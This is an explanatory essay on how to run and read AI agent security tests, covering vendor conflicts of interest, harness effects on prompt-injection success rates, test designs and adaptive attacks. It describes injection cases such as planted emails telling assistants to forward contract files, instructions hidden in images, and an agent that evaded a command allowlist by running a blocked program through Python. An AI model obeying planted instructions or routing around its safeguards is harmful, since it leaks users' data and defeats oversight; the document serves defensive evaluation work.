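A dispute in 2017 shows how a vendor's samples can reverse a ranking. Cylance gave a potential customer 48 files to test with, and its product flagged all of them, while competing products flagged fewer. The customer's engineer became suspicious of nine files, and only two of them contained malware, according to SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*. That leaves 41 malicious files and seven harmless ones. A competitor that classified every file correctly would have flagged only the 41 and scored 85%, against Cylance's 100%. SecurityWeek calculated a false positive rate of just over 14.5% for Cylance, but that is the share of its alarms that were false. Its false positive rate was 100%, because it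 flagged all seven harmless files.

Cylance said it had repackaged known malware to make it look new, which sometimes breaks the malware, and that it hadn't supplied empty files on purpose. That may be true, but the empty files damaged the comparison just as much either way, and the customer wouldn't have noticed without opening them.

Vendors can also block a comparison. Panda Security offered to pay AV-Comparatives to test Panda's product alongside several similar ones. The other vendors refused, and the test never appeared. Readers usually cannot find out about such refusals, which is a good reason to publish a test plan early.

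A company that pays for a test can also get to see it early. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more transparent, and said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the material, and Epoch kept some problems back so it could check the results itself. Holding problems back was the better protection, because outsiders can't verify a promise about training. For an agent-security test, the equivalent is a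 set of attacks that the sponsor doesn't see before the test.

### A special copy for the tester

In 2015 the testing laboratories AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of cheating by submitting antivirus software set up differently from the version its customers used. The software contained Qihoo's own detection engine and one from its competitor Bitdefender. The laboratories found that every copy submitted for testing had Bitdefender's engine on by default and Qihoo's off, while customers' copies had the opposite settings. They said the customers' settings would give "a considerably lower level of protection", according to The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015). The laboratories withdrew all of Qihoo's certifications for the year.

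South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reported that Qihoo denied supplying a special version and withdrew from the three laboratories' tests. Qihoo also accused its competitors Baidu and Tencent of similar practices. AV-Comparatives examined those companies' products and found settings labelled with the names of test laboratories, according to BetaNews' *Antivirus tool stripped of awards after cheating* (2015). It is hard to think of an innocent reason for the labels, though they don't prove that the products behaved differently in a test.

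A later test gives an idea of how much the engine mattered. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* page lists October 2017 protection scores of 1 for the product with its default engine and 4 with the engines of Avira and Bitdefender. The test did not cover the 2015 versions, so the gap in 2015 may have been larger or smaller.

Downloading the public version might not have been enough to avoid golden samples in this case. According to the laboratories' joint statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, some of the versions with Bitdefender's engine were on "ostensibly public sections of the company's websites". A tester needs to get the product the way most customers do and then compare its settings with those of a real customer's copy.

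A similar case occurred in AI in April 2025, when Meta advertised a second-place ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version for download, which later ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. With a hosted agent, the closest substitute for comparing copies is to run the same few scenarios through the laboratory's account and an unconnected customer's account, and look for a difference too large to be chance.

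### What each source of money can distort

CrowdStrike repeatedly called NSS a "pay-to-play" business. NSS answered that it charged no fee for its group tests, and stated in its report on Falcon that it had received no payment for including the product. But vendors, including CrowdStrike, paid NSS for private tests, and readers paid for the public reports. The full comparison cost $2,500, according to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*, although CrowdStrike put the price at about $12,000. Most testers have several sources of income, and each source could distort the results differently.

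| Source of money | Possible bias | Evidence in these disputes | Best safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fees from vendors | Leniency toward regular customers; vendors that won't pay disappear from the ranking | An accusation against NSS, which denied charging a fee | The same fee for everyone, and freedom to test vendors that don't pay |
| A commission from one vendor | The sponsor chooses a favorable method or hides a bad result | Late disclosure and early access at FrontierMath, but no proof of a false score | The tester controls the method and must publish |
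| The laboratory's own money, recovered by selling reprints and badges | More winners bring in more sales | None | Thresholds for awards fixed in advance, with every score published |
| Sales of the report to readers | Striking results sell better, and few people can check them | None, although NSS published a wrong score | A free description of the method, with data for checking |
| Grants | The funder's views influence the choice of questions | None | Name the funder and its rights over the work |
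| Government | Leniency toward domestic companies or those that give early access | None | The same access rules and attacks for every developer |
| Sales of security products | Agents look weaker than they are, so protection looks more necessary | A clear commercial interest, but no proof of a distorted score | Attacks and logs that others can check |

Saying that a test is self-funded only partly explains who paid for it. The test plan in AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) lists the foundation as both sponsor and author of its own test. If accurate, this rules out a hidden sponsor, but readers still need to know who funds the foundation.

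PromptArmor and Snyk rank models and also sell security, so they benefit if all agents look vulnerable, but they have little obvious reason to favor one AI developer over another. Their rankings may therefore deserve more trust than the absolute success rates they report, unless one of the developers is also a customer or partner.

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), from the security company Adversa AI, rates 100 agents on how exposed they are to attack, how much damage they could do if compromised and how good their defenses are. The ratings are based on public evidence rather than a common set of attacks. In its *AIRQ* (2026) announcement, Adversa calls this the first independent security rating for AI agents. The rating appears to be independent of the agents' makers, but Adversa sells security testing for AI systems. The report's advice that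 buyers demand the results of such tests is sensible, and it also serves Adversa's commercial interests.

The evidence behind the ranking is a bigger problem than the conflict of interest. The report describes its profiles as grounded in publicly verifiable evidence, yet only 17% of the credit it gives agents for their defenses has public evidence behind it. Outsiders can't check the claims behind the rest. The overall score also penalizes limited capability, even in an agent with adequate defenses, so it could mislead a buyer who wants a safe and simple agent. Neelou and colleagues do publish their weights and scoring rules, and they warn that closely studied agents can look worse because researchers have found more of their flaws. AIRQ is useful as a list of questions to ask a vendor, but it can't show which of two agents better resists an attack.

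### Paid tests can be sound and unpaid ones careless

NSS took no money for including CrowdStrike's Falcon in its comparison, bought the product against CrowdStrike's wishes and published a bad score despite a lawsuit. It was highly independent of CrowdStrike, but it later admitted that it got the test wrong. *The (testing) world turned upside down* (Harley, 2017) gives another example, a 2006 antivirus test for the magazine Consumer Reports. Many people criticised the testers' method, though Harley doubts that anyone accused them of deliberate deception.

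A test can be impartial even when a vendor pays for it. AV-Comparatives accepts commissions from vendors, yet it helped strip Qihoo of its certifications. Harley, who was writing for the antivirus company ESET and so had his own interest, argues that honest testers can carry out commissioned tests impartially. But he adds that such tests tend to follow the client's wishes, and that the client may make the final decision on which results become public.

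Readers therefore need to know both who paid and what the money bought, including any control over the attacks, early access or power to stop publication. A tester should address each of these points even when there is nothing to declare, because readers can't tell whether a missing statement means there was nothing to declare.

### A model conflict statement

For an imaginary comparison of four email agents, partly funded by the maker of one of them, a good statement might read:

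> Vendor A paid 70% of the cost of this test, and the laboratory paid the rest. No payment depended on the results. Vendors A and C also bought private tests from the laboratory in the past two years, and the laboratory will sell any vendor the right to quote its score, at the same price. The laboratory wrote 120 of the 150 scenarios. Vendor A supplied the other 30, which it had developed against its own previous agent. Vendor A therefore knew those 30 before the test, but no vendor had seen the other 120. The report gives every score with and without Vendor A's scenarios. The laboratory bought all four agents through ordinary customer accounts that did not carry its name. No vendor could stop publication, remove its agent or edit the report. Vendor D asked the laboratory to leave its agent out, and the laboratory refused. Vendor B's terms require consent for published comparisons, and Vendor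 B gave it before testing began. All four vendors received their own results and logs ten days before publication. The laboratory also ran a 40-scenario pilot in January, in which Vendor A's agent came last, and the appendix contains the full results. The private tests for Vendors A and C covered earlier versions of their agents, and those results remain confidential. The laboratory has no other unpublished results for these four agents.

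## Separating the model from its harness

The harness a tester chooses to run a model in can decide the result of a security test. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, GLM-5.2, in six coding harnesses. On two tasks with unrestricted network access and the same planted material each time, the attack success rate was 17.5% in gptme, 25% in Gemini CLI, 50% in Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, and 100% in Claude Code and Codex CLI. GLM-5.2 therefore has no single attack success rate, even on these two tasks. The results don't amount to a ranking of the products, since customers of Claude Code and Codex normally use Anthropic's and OpenAI's own models.

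### How each part of the harness can change the result

In the earlier example, an assistant finds an email telling it to forward the contracts folder. Its harness sends the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, which might forbid sending files to strangers or might only ask the model to be helpful. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested adding warnings to the prompts of coding agents. Generic security warnings gave little protection. Explicit rules about forbidden operations stopped many more attacks, but also made the agents refuse a lot of legitimate work.

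Tool descriptions take up much of what the harness sends. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* reports that the security company Lasso gave the same prompt to two harnesses. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK added 28,595 characters of tool descriptions, while the open-source deepagents put 7,041 characters of its own instructions after the tester's prompt. The wording of tool descriptions can matter as well as their length. For example, a description that limits the email tool to recipients the user has named gives the model a reason to refuse the planted request.

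The harness can also mark the email as untrusted, for example by adding a warning. How it presents the text may matter more than the label. Fu and colleagues planted the same instructions in a static file, in a log, and in an error message returned after the agent's own action. The attack success rates were 8.9%, 35.6% and 93.3% respectively with GPT-5.4-mini, and 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that doesn't follow planted instructions in a document might therefore follow them if the harness presents them as the result of the agent's last step.

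Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation. If the assistant saves a note to copy all contracts to an outside address, the next run starts with the attacker's instruction. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark of 328 cases involving the persistent parts of a harness, isolates the harness's state so that one case can't contaminate another. Context trimming, which shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit, could stop an attack by dropping the planted email before the model acts on it, or help one by dropping the user's warning not to send anything outside the company.

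Limits on turns can make an agent look safer than it is. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) places the injected text at different points in a sequence of tool calls and varies the maximum number of turns. If the fourth call would return the attack but the harness stops after three, the model never sees it, and a careless tester would record a successful defense. Retries can help the attacker, because a malicious service can repeat its instruction each time.

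When the model asks to use a tool, the harness decides whether to run it. Zhu and colleagues tested nine security mechanisms, most of which act at this point, by switching each one on and off while keeping the other settings fixed. They ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times, for a total of 2,500 runs across 23 coding tasks. Programs then checked files, databases and network records for finished work and for harm. The attack success rate below is the share of those checks that found harm, so a single run can count more than once.

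| Mechanism | Attack success, off → on | Legitimate work done, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval of actions | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Permissions for external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Injection filter (gptme only) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
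| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |

Each mechanism has its own two to four tasks, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. The averages also hide large differences between harnesses. Limits on file locations cut attack success from 100% to 0% in Codex CLI but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. When Zhu and colleagues marked a project as untrusted, Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 runs, so it got a perfect security score but finished no work. In one run with a list of allowed commands, Qwen Code blocked a malicious program, but the agent then ran it through the Python interpreter, which was on the list.

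The approval figures depend heavily on who reviews the requests. When automatic approval was off, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered them in place of a user. With that reviewer, attack success was 81.7% in Codex CLI and 0% in Qwen Code, though Qwen Code also did only half of its legitimate work. A tired employee who approves every request would produce results much closer to those with automatic approval.

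The company that hosts the model may add its own filters. In Lasso's study, where the agents under test were the attackers, all requests went through the same Azure content filter. On four missions, the filter blocked about 20 of the attacks that GPT-5.4 launched from deepagents but none of those it launched from the Claude Agent SDK, because the two harnesses format their requests differently. A tester who doesn't record blocked requests may attribute the filter's effects to the model.

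### Whether the harness affects every model equally

Zhu and colleagues used a single model, so their results can't show whether a change of harness would affect another model in the same way. Studies with more models suggest that the effect differs between models, in which case a tester couldn't measure it once for each harness and subtract it from every score.

The clearest evidence about security comes from *AgentCanary* (2026), which ran eight models in each of three harnesses with the same tasks and judge. The average security scores were nearly equal, at 51.8 in OpenClaw, 50.4 in Hermes and 52.3 in NanoClaw. But individual models' scores differed by up to 15 points between harnesses, and no harness was best for every model. *ClawSafety* (2026), which tested five models in 2,520 runs, likewise concludes that safety depends on the combination of model and harness.

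*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found the same pattern in tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras registered the design in advance and scored 60,112 answers from six models. Overall, the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But one harness, which splits a question between several workers, worsened Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score by 16.8 points and improved Llama 4's by 18.8. That harness left the multiple-choice options out of most of the questions it gave the workers, so it may have changed what the test measured as well as how the models behaved.

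Tests of software repair show similar reversals. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched the public results of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repair tasks, for cases where two harnesses had each run the same two models. In six of nine cases, the gap between the harnesses changed significantly with the model, and in some the harnesses' order reversed. They conclude that no fixed correction for the harness can recover a ranking of models from these results. But different teams submitted the results, so some of the differences may reflect how much effort each team put in.

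Sometimes the harness matters much less. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses. Each model's pass rate differed by at most 8 points across harnesses, although the tokens it used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The test included no attacker. A security tester can't know in advance whether the effect will be small, so it is worth checking on a few scenarios.

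### The attacker's harness and the defender's

A study by the company Lasso drew attention in August 2026 as evidence that the harness matters as much as the model. The study, which reached the public through the trade press, varied the attacker's harness. Five models each ran 20 missions against simulated applications, five times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 1,000 attacks. The targets didn't change, so the study provides no evidence about which harness better protects an agent.

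*AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that deepagents and the Claude Agent SDK did about equally well when averaged over all the models. The largest difference was for Kimi K2.6, which succeeded in 22 attacks (roughly 24%) in deepagents and one (roughly 1%) in the SDK. The SDK uses Anthropic's protocol, and the software that translated it for other companies' models worked so badly with Kimi that its attacks lasted 1.0 turn on average, compared with 14.3 in deepagents. Claude Sonnet 5 got almost the same results in both harnesses. The Kimi gap therefore comes from a compatibility problem, and gives little reason to think that one harness organises attacks better. It still matters for anyone who tests agents with an attacking agent, because a fault in the attacker's harness can make any defender look strong.

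Ghostcommit, an attack that hides instructions in an image, gives better evidence about the defender's harness. Malwarebytes' *ghostcommit attack hides malicious ai instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet followed the instructions and wrote secrets into source code when it ran in the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity, but refused in Claude Code. The ASSET Research Group tested 11 combinations of tool and model, according to Hyrax (2026). Cursor and Antigravity leaked secrets with models from several companies, while Claude Code refused with all three Anthropic models tested in it. Results from one attack can't establish a general success rate for any of the tools. The harness's name alone is also a poor guide to the result, since Claude Code was at 100% in Zhu and colleagues' network tasks with GLM-5.2. Both the attacks and the models differed between the two studies,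 so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

### A hypothetical reversal

Suppose a laboratory tests two invented models, A and B, in two invented harnesses, X and Y. It uses the same scenarios throughout and gets these attack success rates:

| Hypothetical results | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 24% |
| Model B | 12% | 10% |

Model A is better by 4 points in harness X, but model B is better by 14 in harness Y. Both rankings are correct, and a laboratory using only one harness would have published one ranking without knowing about the other.

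The interaction is how much the gap between the models changes when the harness changes. A's rate minus B's is −4 points in X and +14 points in Y, so the interaction is 14 − (−4) = 18 points. If it were zero, moving from X to Y would add the same number of points to both models' rates, and the same model would be better in both harnesses.

Averaging across harnesses doesn't solve the problem. A company that uses harness X would be less safe with B, even though B's average is 5 points better than A's (11% against 16%). *MedicalHarness* (2026), which applies the idea to medical tasks, covers designs in which every model runs in every harness. It defines a score as the sum of the overall mean, a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction between model and harness, and the variation between runs. In the example, the overall mean is 13.5%. A's average is 2.5 points above it and X's average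 is 3.5 points below it, so with no interaction A would score 12.5% in X. A scores 8%, so the interaction for that pair is −4.5 points.

Now suppose the laboratory had tested only A in X and B in Y. It would have seen 8% and 10%, and might have announced that A is slightly safer. But the 2-point gap combines a change of model with a change of harness, and there are two equally valid ways to divide it:

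- With B in X as the stepping stone, the model accounts for 4 points in A's favor and the harness for 2 points in B's favor.
- With A in Y as the stepping stone, the model accounts for 14 points in B's favor and the harness for 16 points in A's favor.

The laboratory hasn't tested either model in the other's harness. Its two figures are consistent with A being the better model, with B being the better model, and with the models being equally good and the harnesses causing the whole difference. More runs would make the 8% and the 10% more precise, but they wouldn't show which of these explanations is right.

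*Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of instructions planted in software projects, found that attacks succeeded most often against Codex with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and that Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the most resistant. The paper describes this as a difference between "agent implementations", which is reasonable if the phrase covers both model and harness. The result isn't evidence that Sonnet 4.6 is a more resistant model or that Claude Code is a more protective harness.

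### What each design estimates

Testers can also use the same two figures to compare complete agents. If A's maker sells harness X and B's maker sells harness Y, then 8% against 10% is the comparison that a buyer choosing between the two agents needs. Testers go wrong when they use results from one test design to answer a question that requires another.

| Design | What it estimates | What it leaves unknown |
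|---|---|---|
| All models in one common harness | The difference between the models in that harness | Whether the order holds in any other harness |
| Each model in its native harness | The difference between complete agents as their makers supply them | How much of the difference comes from the model |
| Every model in several harnesses | The difference between models in each harness, the average effect of each harness, and the interaction | What would happen in harnesses outside the set |

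Snyk's four fixed archetypes are common harnesses, while Trajectory Labs' comparison of Claude Code and Codex mostly follows the native design. *HarnessSafe* runs two experiments, one comparing seven combinations of harness and model and the other changing the model inside Claude Code. Testers still have to make choices when they use a native harness. *HarnessSafe* used each harness's most permissive settings for running without a user, which many customers would never choose.

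*AgentCanary* uses a fully crossed design, which gives the most information but costs the most to run. This design is often impossible with commercial agents because the vendor may allow only its own models. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) takes a more practical approach, testing four command-line agents and some combinations of those agents with other models.

### Whether a common harness is fair

A common harness can favor one developer's model, even though the usual argument for it is that it treats every model alike. Developers train their models on examples of agents at work, and those examples lay out instructions, tool calls and results in particular ways. If the common harness resembles one developer's examples, that developer's model gets a familiar environment and the other models don't.

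*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* offers a similar explanation for why attacks in its tests succeeded less often in coding scenarios (2.51%) than in other tool-use scenarios (4.82%). The coding conversations came from real agents, so they may have looked more like the models' safety training. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because most training data are secret.

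Fu and colleagues' results show how far a common harness can be from the native ones. In mini-swe-agent, a research harness, attacks succeeded in 94.8% of runs across five models. In Codex and Claude Code, which are OpenAI's and Anthropic's own products, the rates were 61.3% and 58.7%. The first figure pools several models, so the comparison is rough, but there are at least three possible reasons for such a large gap:

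- The native harnesses may have better safeguards.
- Each model may behave more safely in the environment that its maker trained it for.
- Attacks written for the research harness may work less well elsewhere. When Fu and colleagues reworded several of the failed attacks in less explicit language, many succeeded again.

The experiment can't separate these reasons. The third also affects *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), which found that the same model's vulnerability varied substantially between coding harnesses. The paper attributes this mainly to differences in system prompts and in how the harnesses organise the input, but the team had optimised its attacks in one harness before trying them in the others.

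An unfamiliar harness can also make a model look safer than it is. An email assistant with the translation problem that Kimi had in Lasso's study, for example, might never open the planted email. If a model finishes 90% of legitimate tasks in its native harness but only 40% in the common one, a low attack success rate in the common harness is weak evidence that the model is safe.

A common harness can also make so many decisions that the model hardly matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from ComtradeBench, a test of collecting trade-style records from an unreliable source. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8. The harness handled retries, page turning, duplicate records and the final submission, all of which the test was supposed to measure. In a separate fault,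 the scoring program gave invented records the same mark as correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with all four combinations of old and new harness and old and new scoring. Correcting only the scoring left every model tied. Changing only the harness, so that the models made the decisions themselves, produced real differences, but the old scoring program graded them badly. Only the two changes together gave a meaningful spread of scores, from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for the weakest models in the full set of eight. The zeros need some caution, because the new harness also required models to copy out all the records, and a weak model could fail at that alone.

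Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that a test of models must leave to the model every decision it claims to measure. In a security test, a common harness that blocks all outgoing email would give every model 0% on the contracts scenario, regardless of how the models differ. That result would still be useful for checking whether the block works. The harness can also change the ranking of models when the scoring is sound. On τ-bench, an established test of customer-service agents, switching between four official harnesses changed the ranking and moved the same model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both findings concern capability, and nobody has yet repeated the four-harness experiment with attacks.

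### A procedure for a limited budget

Few testers can afford to run every model in every harness. Suppose a laboratory has four models, 100 scenarios and five runs of each scenario. Running all four models in a common harness and in all four native ones would take 4 × 5 × 500 = 10,000 runs, if the vendors allowed it. The laboratory can learn most of what it needs with fewer than half as many:

1. **Run every model in one common harness** on all the scenarios, which takes 2,000 runs. Choose a harness that none of the developers made, and publish its code. Check first that each model can call the tools properly and finish legitimate tasks.
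2. **Run every model in its native harness** on the same scenarios, which takes another 2,000. Use the settings that an ordinary customer would get, and describe any change needed to run without a person.
3. **Cross a small subset.** Take two models and run each in the other's native harness on 30 of the scenarios, which adds 2 × 30 × 5 = 300 runs. The results from step 2 for the same 30 scenarios supply the other half of the table.
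4. **Change one thing at a time** in a configuration that readers care about. Four such checks on the 30 scenarios take 600 runs, for a total of 4,900.

The test plan should name the crossed models and scenarios, so that nobody can pick the pair with the most convenient results afterward. The laboratory should draw the 30 scenarios at random from each category of attack. Thirty are enough to reveal a large reversal but not a small one, and the laboratory must separately calculate how many it needs for a given precision. If neither native harness accepts the other company's model, the laboratory can use a second independent harness for both models and report that it couldn't cross the native ones.

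For the checks in step 4, the laboratory might remove the marking of untrusted content, replace the system prompt, turn on approval requests or raise the turn limit. It should restore the original configuration after each check so that any difference in results has only one possible cause. Testing one change at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of settings. For example, approval requests might add a lot of protection while the network is open but none once it is closed. Where a vendor recommends several safeguards together, the laboratory should also test the full set.

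Michael Sromin, an engineer at Lasso, sensibly suggests reporting how much protocol translation degrades results separately from the effect of the harness. One way to measure this is to run a model in the same harness both directly and through the translation software. If legitimate tasks start to fail with translation, the laboratory should fix the connection before publishing any attack results.

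The report should give the common, native and crossed results separately. If one model does better in every harness tested, the laboratory can call it more resistant in those harnesses. If the order reverses between harnesses, there is no overall winner, and the reversal is the most useful finding for a buyer, who can look up the results for the harness closest to their own.

### The configuration record

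Readers can't use any of this unless they know which model and harness ran. Liu and colleagues found a single usable model label on only 61 of the 134 entries for SWE-bench Verified, and the same model sometimes appeared under different names. Even correct names for the model and harness aren't enough to identify what ran, because three entries with the same harness name and the same model, from different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

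A full record for each configuration contains:

- the exact model identifier, the company hosting the model, the dates of the runs, and the reasoning effort and sampling settings
- the harness version, with the source commit and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the installed software, as Zhu and colleagues recorded
- the system prompt and tool descriptions as the model received them, and any marking of untrusted content
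- the permissions in force for files, commands, networks and external tools
- who or what answered approval requests, and under which instructions
- the contents of memory at the start, and whether anything carried over between runs
- the context limit and trimming method, and the limits on turns and retries
- any filters in the harness or at the host, with the number of requests they blocked
- any software that translated between the model and the harness
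- the same details for the attacker's harness, if an agent carried out the attacks

The safest way to capture the prompt and tool descriptions is to log the complete request on every turn, because the harness may add thousands of characters that the tester never wrote. The settings file records the permissions the tester requested. To check whether the harness enforces them, the tester can have the agent try a harmless forbidden action, such as writing to a blocked folder.

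Testers will lack some information about closed products. When Zhu and colleagues examined the documentation and available code of 40 harnesses, they couldn't establish the status of 69 of the 130 security mechanisms they looked for in closed-source products, including the injection filter in all 13 products. A tester should record such mechanisms as "unknown" and ask the vendor, since a blank could also mean that the product has no filter. Some vendors will have good reasons for refusing to disclose their system prompts. The laboratory can still test the complete agent, but it can't then say which part stopped the attacks.

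## Choosing attacks and checking that they work

The choice of attacks can change a result as much as the choice of harness. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described a test of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich, succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for the same model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

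### Start from a threat model

A threat model describes the attacker: what that person controls, knows, wants and can spend. For the assistant with access to a contracts folder, a tester might write:

> The attacker can send the user one email and controls nothing else in the mailbox. The attacker knows which agent the user has and can practise on a private copy, but can't read the user's other messages. The goal is to get any file from the contracts folder to an outside address without the summary mentioning it. The attacker gets 100 tries at each scenario.

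What the attacker controlled made a large difference in a 2025 competition run by Gray Swan, a company that hosts public contests in attacking AI. Participants could either chat with an agent directly or plant text in the material it read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and planted ones 27.1%. If a test combines the two, its overall success rate depends on the proportion of each.

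An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internals, those who see the probabilities behind its output, and those who see only the output. They also varied what the attacker knew about a defense called MELON, which runs the model a second time with a different request to check whether planted text is controlling it. Their automated attack beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing about it and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. When testing a product that many people can buy and study, it is safer to assume that attackers have full knowledge.

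In the competition that CAISI analysed, participants saw the whole conversation leading up to the planted text and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* therefore treats its success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The bound holds as far as the attackers' information is concerned, but the rates are averages that include thousands of failed experiments by people of very different skill, so a determined expert could exceed them.

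The same competition shows why testers need to define the attacker's goal precisely. An attack usually counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer concealed this from the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the harmful thing in about 16% of attempts, but its published attack success rate is 8.5%. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who doesn't care about being noticed.

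A resistance rate means little unless the attacker's budget is reported with it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the study's maximum budget.

### Fixed sets, competitions and adaptive attackers

Testers mainly get their attacks by replaying a fixed set, inviting people to compete, or having a program write attacks and revise them based on the agent's responses.

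| | Fixed set | Human competition | Automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Low, since real attackers change what fails | High, though prizes and rules shape what people try | Fairly high, but limited by the program's skill |
| Repeatability | High | Very low | Moderate, because the same program writes different attacks each time |
| Cost | Low | High | Moderate, and rises with the attempt budget |
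| Leakage into training | Almost certain once public | Likely if developers receive the attacks | Possible, because the vendor of a hosted model receives every attempt |

A fixed set of attacks is the easiest to rerun and is good for checking whether a known weakness has returned. But it measures robustness only to what *AutoPI* (2026) calls "a frozen distribution" of attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by testing 12 published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, using the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat each one. Against most of the defenses, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Success rates rose from as little as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to more than 95% for two defenses that rely on careful prompting, and from 2% to 96% for a model trained to resist planted instructions. Google's Model Armor,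 one of the candidates for SecureIQLab's product test, also failed more than 90% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues matched each attack to the defense it targeted and used different benchmarks for different defenses, so they warn that their results can't rank the 12 defenses. The study is still strong evidence against trusting a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks.

Another problem is that an attack can be overfitted to the tasks used to develop it. CAISI guarded against this by developing its attacks on a random subset of tasks in a simulated workplace and measuring them on held-out tasks. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, for travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. So the rise to 81% reflects a weakness in the model more than a quirk of a few tasks. However, CAISI tested only one model this way, so its results don't show whether the same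 effort would have been as effective against a rival model.

Competitions bring in a wider range of attack ideas than a laboratory's own staff can supply. Gray Swan's 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes and drew almost 2,000 people, who made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. They succeeded more than 60,000 times and broke every model in every scenario. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* used the successful attempts to build the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, a set of 4,700 attacks, and ran it against 19 models. Models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios when tested with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios when tested with ten. Gray Swan planned to keep the leaderboard private and add attacks from later contests, which limits leakage but prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

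The later competition, which CAISI helped to analyse, offered $40,000 in prizes. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, whose model had the lowest rate, had proposed the competition and advised on its design. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so attackers couldn't easily favour any developer. Afterward, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, so rerunning those attacks would partly measure which developers had trained on them.

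Gray Swan now repeats the contest with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025 and five more by August 2026. It also describes a separate bounty, which Reflection is co-sponsoring, for attacks on production harnesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan argues that fixed tests without adaptive attacks give "a false sense of security". His company benefits if testers believe this, but the evidence from CAISI and from Nasr and colleagues supports it.

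Automated attackers are cheaper than crowds and can keep going when people would lose interest. They typically propose an attack, score the response, keep the attempts that came closest and try again. In 2025 they still lagged behind people. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human contest collectively succeeded every time. That comparison was uneven because it set hundreds of people against one program, and the models that write attacks have improved a lot since. The November 2026 study of agent swarms found that each increase in the attacker's strength lowered the defenders' scores.

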